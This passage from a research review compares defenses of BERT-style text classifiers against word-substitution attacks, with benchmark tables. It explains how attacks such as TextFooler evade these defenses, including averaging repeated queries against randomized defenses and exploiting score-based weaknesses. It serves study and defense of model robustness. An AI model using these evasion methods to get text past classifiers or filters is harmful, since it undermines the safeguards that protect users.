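Including synonyms of synonyms mattered most. Joint updating came third, although Zhou and colleagues had called it the crucial property behind DNE's robustness. The ensemble contributed least, and accuracy under the unfiltered GA attack was still 66.0% with a single random copy. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from training rather than from averaging at prediction time.

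The losses in the last column add up to 101.8 points, more than the 75.4 points that could be lost, so the parts must depend on one another. With both synonyms of synonyms and the search removed, accuracy under this attack was 17.0%.

To test the effect of blending itself, Zhou and colleagues kept the search but started it from a single randomly chosen word instead of a blend. Accuracy under the unfiltered GA attack was 54.6%, compared with 78.2% for blends with all the Dirichlet parameters set to 1. Clean accuracy was higher with single words, at 85.0% compared with 82.4%.

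The ablation probably did not use the settings that Zhou and colleagues reported for all their experiments. In the paper's table of results for different Dirichlet parameters, the ablation's full DNE row matches the entry with a parameter of 0.1 for synonyms and synonyms of synonyms weighted a tenth as much. The entry for the reported settings shows an accuracy of 81.6% on clean text and 78.2% under the unfiltered GA attack. That is 4.6 points lower on clean text and 2.8 points higher under attack than with the ablation's settings.

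### A guarantee without a proof

Zhou and colleagues wrote that by minimizing the error at the worst points, they could "guarantee with high probability" that the model was robust anywhere in the hull. They gave neither a probability nor a proof, and they acknowledged that DNE does not provide certified lower bounds as IBP does. Their search finds only local worst points, so a worse one may exist elsewhere in the hull. The guarantee is best read as the aim of the training.

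SAFER illustrates what a real guarantee requires. For each word x, Ye and colleagues calculated q_x, the smallest overlap between the word's replacement list and the list of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. They proved that an attacker who may change R words can shift a label's share of the vote by at most

q_X = 1 − Π q_x

where the product runs over the R words with the least overlap. If the winning label leads by more than 2q_X, no allowed attack can change the result. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 99% for each, q_X is about 9.6%, so the winner needs a lead of more than 19.1 points. The vote shares are estimates from random copies, so the certificate holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Zhou and colleagues derived no such bound for DNE.

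### When the attacker uses a different list

In the main tests, the defender trained on the same synonym set that the attacker used, a setting Zhou and colleagues took from Jia and colleagues. This gives DNE a large advantage because the classifier trains on the regions the attacker will choose from, whereas a real attacker could go outside them.

They also ran one test in which the defender did not know how the attacker chose synonyms. They trained convolutional networks and LSTMs on the usual sets and attacked them with TextFooler, which used its own method of finding synonyms. DNE's average accuracy exceeded that of adversarial training by 30.6 points on AG News and 13.4 points on IMDB.

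Zhou and colleagues reported only these gains, not the accuracies. A gain of 13.4 points could mean 80% accuracy against 66.6%, or 15% against 1.6%. The test therefore shows that DNE's advantage over adversarial training did not depend entirely on a shared list, but not how often the defended classifiers were right. Li and colleagues, including Chang and two other DNE authors, later published the accuracies for DNE with BERT, which were much lower when the attacker and defender used different lists.

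## Did the defenses hold up against stronger and better-informed attackers?

In 2021 Li and colleagues compared eleven defenses, including DNE, under the same conditions. Developers had previously tested their defenses against different attacks, with different limits on how many words the attacker could change and how often it could query the model. Li and colleagues built every defense on BERT and reran the attacks on each defended model.

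### DNE against an unfamiliar synonym list

In these tests, the attacker and the defender used different synonym sets. The attacker's set came from word embeddings adjusted so that neighboring words are synonyms. DNE trained on neighbors in GloVe, a standard set of embeddings without that adjustment.

Li and colleagues also limited the attacker, because they thought it too difficult for any defense to resist an attack that may change every word. The attacker had to stay within these limits:

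- at most 50 synonyms for each word
- changes to at most 30% of the words in an AG News text, or 10% in an IMDB review
- at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news text and 10,400 for an average review
- a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts, as measured by a separate model

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the defenses. BERT-Attack is a greedy attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own defense.

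| Defense | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

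DNE improved on undefended BERT in every test, but under TextFooler it ranked only ninth of the eleven defenses on AG News and fifth on IMDB. TextFooler did need more queries to attack DNE, averaging 1,223 per IMDB review compared with 488 against undefended BERT.

Li and colleagues attributed DNE's poor results mainly to the difference between its synonym set and the attacker's. When they let DNE train on the attacker's set, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9%, and SAFER's rose from 31.8% to 46.6% with the same change.

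The synonym sets explain only part of the gap between these results and DNE's original ones. In the original tests, an LSTM with DNE kept 89.4% accuracy on AG News under the unfiltered GA attack, 60.7 points more than BERT with DNE kept under TextFooler. Sharing the synonym set recovered 16.2 of those points. The rest must come from other differences between the tests:

- Li and colleagues used BERT instead of an LSTM.
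- TextFooler could choose from 50 candidates per word, while GA considers eight neighbors.
- Li and colleagues took a plain average of the model's outputs over the random copies, while the original DNE gives confident copies more weight.

They did not change these one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

Even the 16.2 points may not be due only to the attacker choosing unfamiliar words. Li and colleagues acknowledged that neighbors in GloVe are not always synonyms, so DNE may have trained on a worse list as well as a different one. The lists also overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list were in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. Li and colleagues did not report the share of the attacker's synonyms that DNE had trained on, which matters more for the defense.

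An attacker without these limits could succeed more often. When Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on AG News with unlimited queries, 15.7% of attacks on BERT with SAFER failed, fewer than the 18.2% that failed on BERT alone. In Li and colleagues' test, which limited queries, the figures were 33.9% and 20.4%. The two teams' versions of SAFER also used different numbers of random copies, so the query limit may not explain the whole difference. Gupta and colleagues did not test DNE.

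### Adversarial training without a synonym list

FreeLB++ did better than DNE in most of these tests without using synonyms at all. It is a variant of FreeLB, a 2020 method that adds a small vector δ to the embeddings of a training text and trains the classifier on the result. FreeLB chooses δ by repeating the step

δ ← Π(δ + α g/‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size and Π shortens δ whenever its length exceeds a limit ε. Researchers usually set ε to a very small value, such as 0.01.

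Li and colleagues removed ε, the limit on the length of δ, the change made to the embeddings. Each step moves δ by at most α, so the number of steps t still limits its length to tα. On AG News, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and removing the limit gave the same result. With 30 steps, accuracy reached 51.5%. With more steps, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack declined, perhaps because the altered embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

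DNE searches only among blends of listed synonyms, while FreeLB++ can move an embedding in any direction. This may be why FreeLB++ did better against words that were not on the defender's list. Its 51.5% was also higher than the 44.9% that DNE reached with the attacker's list.

The comparison somewhat favors FreeLB++. Li and colleagues appear to have chosen its number of steps based on accuracy under the same three attacks used in the benchmark, but they took the other defenses' settings from the original papers. FreeLB++'s lead also depended on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it scored 41.8%, about the same as DNE and lower than the original FreeLB's 43.9%.

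### Why a majority vote can look safer than it is

SAFER, like DNE, classifies several randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. On AG News under TextFooler, Li and colleagues measured 31.8% accuracy when SAFER averaged the classifier's scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Accuracy on unattacked text was 94.3% with either method.

Most of this gain probably comes from TextFooler's reliance on scores. Suppose the classifier gives "sports" a probability of 90% on each of 100 copies, and a synonym swap lowers this to 80%. The average probability falls by ten points, so TextFooler can detect that the swap helped. But all 100 copies still vote for "sports", so the vote share stays at 100%. If no synonym changes the vote share, TextFooler leaves that word unchanged, even though several such swaps together might have changed the label.

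Results for another randomized defense, RanMASK, support this explanation. RanMASK hides a random share of the words in each copy. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way, and switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6%. With 90% hidden, the copies differ more, so an attacker can still see some progress in the vote share. The same switch raised accuracy only from 37.9% to 47.9%.

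Li and colleagues expected voting to make real systems harder to attack, but while researchers lacked effective attacks on voting defenses, they considered it unfair to compare these with other defenses. For future tests, they recommended that researchers average the scores when they want to show that a new defense works, and report results for a defender who cannot see the attacker's synonym set.

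The original DNE tests used a weighted average, so the attacker did receive scores. But DNE draws new random blends for every query, so the same text's score varies between queries. An attacker could query each candidate several times and average the results, as Tramèr and colleagues did against randomized image defenses. Li and colleagues did not report doing this, so their results for DNE may also overstate its robustness.

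### Evidence on DISP

Wang and colleagues compared DISP with their own defense, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V). RS&V makes 25 copies of a text and replaces most of the words in each with random synonyms, leaving the most common words alone. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across all the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the original text, RS&V flags the text as adversarial and outputs the new label.

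In static tests of BERT on IMDB, average accuracy across five attacks was 14.6% without a defense, 66.6% with DISP, 82.0% with FGWS (which replaces rare words with common synonyms) and 88.7% with RS&V. DISP helped less with a convolutional network, raising average accuracy from 5.7% to 49.3%, while RS&V raised it to 80.3%.

Wang and colleagues then tested a convolutional network on AG News, letting the attacker target the classifier and the defense together. The table gives accuracy in percent for static and direct attacks. PSO, like GA, searches using a population of altered texts, and HLA is an attack that uses only the model's labels.

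| Attack | No defense | DISP, static | FGWS, static | FGWS, direct | RS&V, static | RS&V, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

Against GA, FGWS added 32.6 points in the static test but only 4.7 when the attacker could query it. Wang and colleagues suggested that the attacker had avoided rare words. They reran existing attacks and did not describe designing new ones, so an attack built for FGWS might do even better.

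RS&V lost little accuracy, which Wang and colleagues credited to its randomness. An attack that averages over the randomness might reduce RS&V's accuracy further, but they did not report trying one.

They left DISP out of the direct test because running its extra models for every query would have taken too much computing. That might be a burden for a researcher testing thousands of texts with several attacks, but it would not protect DISP from a patient attacker trying to get one message past a filter. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, TextFooler needed about 334 queries per AG News text against undefended BERT. At the speed Bao and colleagues measured for DISP on shorter texts, that many queries would take about 13 seconds.

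DISP may well lose accuracy too, because its static results in the table are close to FGWS's and its discriminator missed many of the altered words in the original tests. An attacker who can query the whole system could keep the swaps that the discriminator misses. DISP also has no random step, so the attacker would get the same answer each time. But its discriminator has no simple rule, such as a frequency threshold, that an attacker could learn to avoid. The FGWS result therefore suggests a weakness in DISP but doesn't show how large it is.

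Bao and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they used TextFooler to attack BERT defended by DISP. They said they had modified the defenses' code to test them under such attacks, but did not say whether the attacker queried DISP itself. DISP raised accuracy under attack from 39.8% to 70.4% on SST-2, from 16.9% to 42.2% on MR (another collection of sentences from film reviews), and from 11.3% to 35.1% on MNLI.

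These figures may be too high, because Bao and colleagues' attack seems relatively weak. It left undefended BERT with 39.8% accuracy on SST-2, whereas only 4.8% of TextFooler attacks failed against BERT in Gupta and colleagues' test. Bao and colleagues' own defense, ADFAR, scored 75.6% on SST-2 in their test, but only 19.5% of attacks on it failed in Gupta and colleagues' test.

Gupta and colleagues' own rewriter works on the same principle as DISP. The average number of queries differed between the defenses they tested, which indicates that they ran the attacks on the defended systems. With the rewriter, the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2, from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News and from 1.1% to 16.1% on MNLI. Repairing text can therefore help against an attacker who queries the whole system, though the benefit varies widely between tasks. Larger rewriters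 did better. On SST-2, 11.3% of attacks failed against a rewriter with 60 million parameters and 39.3% against one with 3 billion.

A brief search found no published adaptive attack on DISP or DNE.

### Tests and defenses from 2025 and 2026

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the benchmark by Li and colleagues to six datasets, including paraphrase and commonsense reasoning tasks. Its first author, Yang Wang, is not the Wang who led the RS&V study. The new benchmark includes neither DNE nor DISP. Wang and Lin said that DNE improves robustness but objected that it needs a synonym list prepared in advance, since a defender should not rely on knowing how the attacker finds synonyms.

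Newer pretrained models were not much harder to fool. On one dataset, the TextFooler attack cut BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6%. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type, fell from 95.2% to 8.6%.

Wang and Lin also discussed a problem similar to the one with majority votes. If a model is extremely confident in all its answers, its scores barely change when the attacker swaps a word, so the attacker cannot tell which swaps help. The model then seems robust, although its answers may be just as easy to change. The defenses that did best in their tests make the model less confident during training. Wang and Lin still used TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings, because the software library they relied on offered only attacks from before 2021.

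There is less evidence on large language models used as classifiers. Wang and Lin left out two small ones, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, because they were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) wrote that large language models are also susceptible to adversarial examples in text classification. They cited papers from 2023 and 2024 but did not test such a model. It is therefore unclear how often word swaps fool the much stronger models of late 2026.

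Bouri and Saoud reported one of the highest scores for a new defense. Their method calculates a limit M_ij on how quickly each output i of a network layer can change with each input j. If an attacker shifts the inputs by amounts δ_j, output i can change by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Training adds the sum of all the limits to the loss, which pushes the network toward smaller changes. Bouri and Saoud reported that BERT trained this way on IMDB reached 92.1% clean accuracy and 90.6% under the TextFooler attack. S4, a newer type of sequence model, reached only 52.6% under the same attack.

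Bouri and Saoud list DNE's accuracy as 90.4% on clean text and 28.0% under TextFooler. They apparently copied these figures from Li and colleagues rather than testing DNE again, since both match exactly, as do the figures for undefended BERT and FreeLB++. Their own test used 500 reviews and TextFooler's default settings, while Li and colleagues used 1,000 reviews and let the attacker change only 10% of the words. The difference between 28.0% and 90.6% is therefore not a fair measure of progress since DNE. The 84.4% scored by Text-CRS, a 2024 defense, is a better comparison because Bouri and Saoud took their settings from it.

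In 2026, Bouri and colleagues developed a related certified defense, and *RTD-Guard* presented a detector that, like DISP, looks for replaced words.
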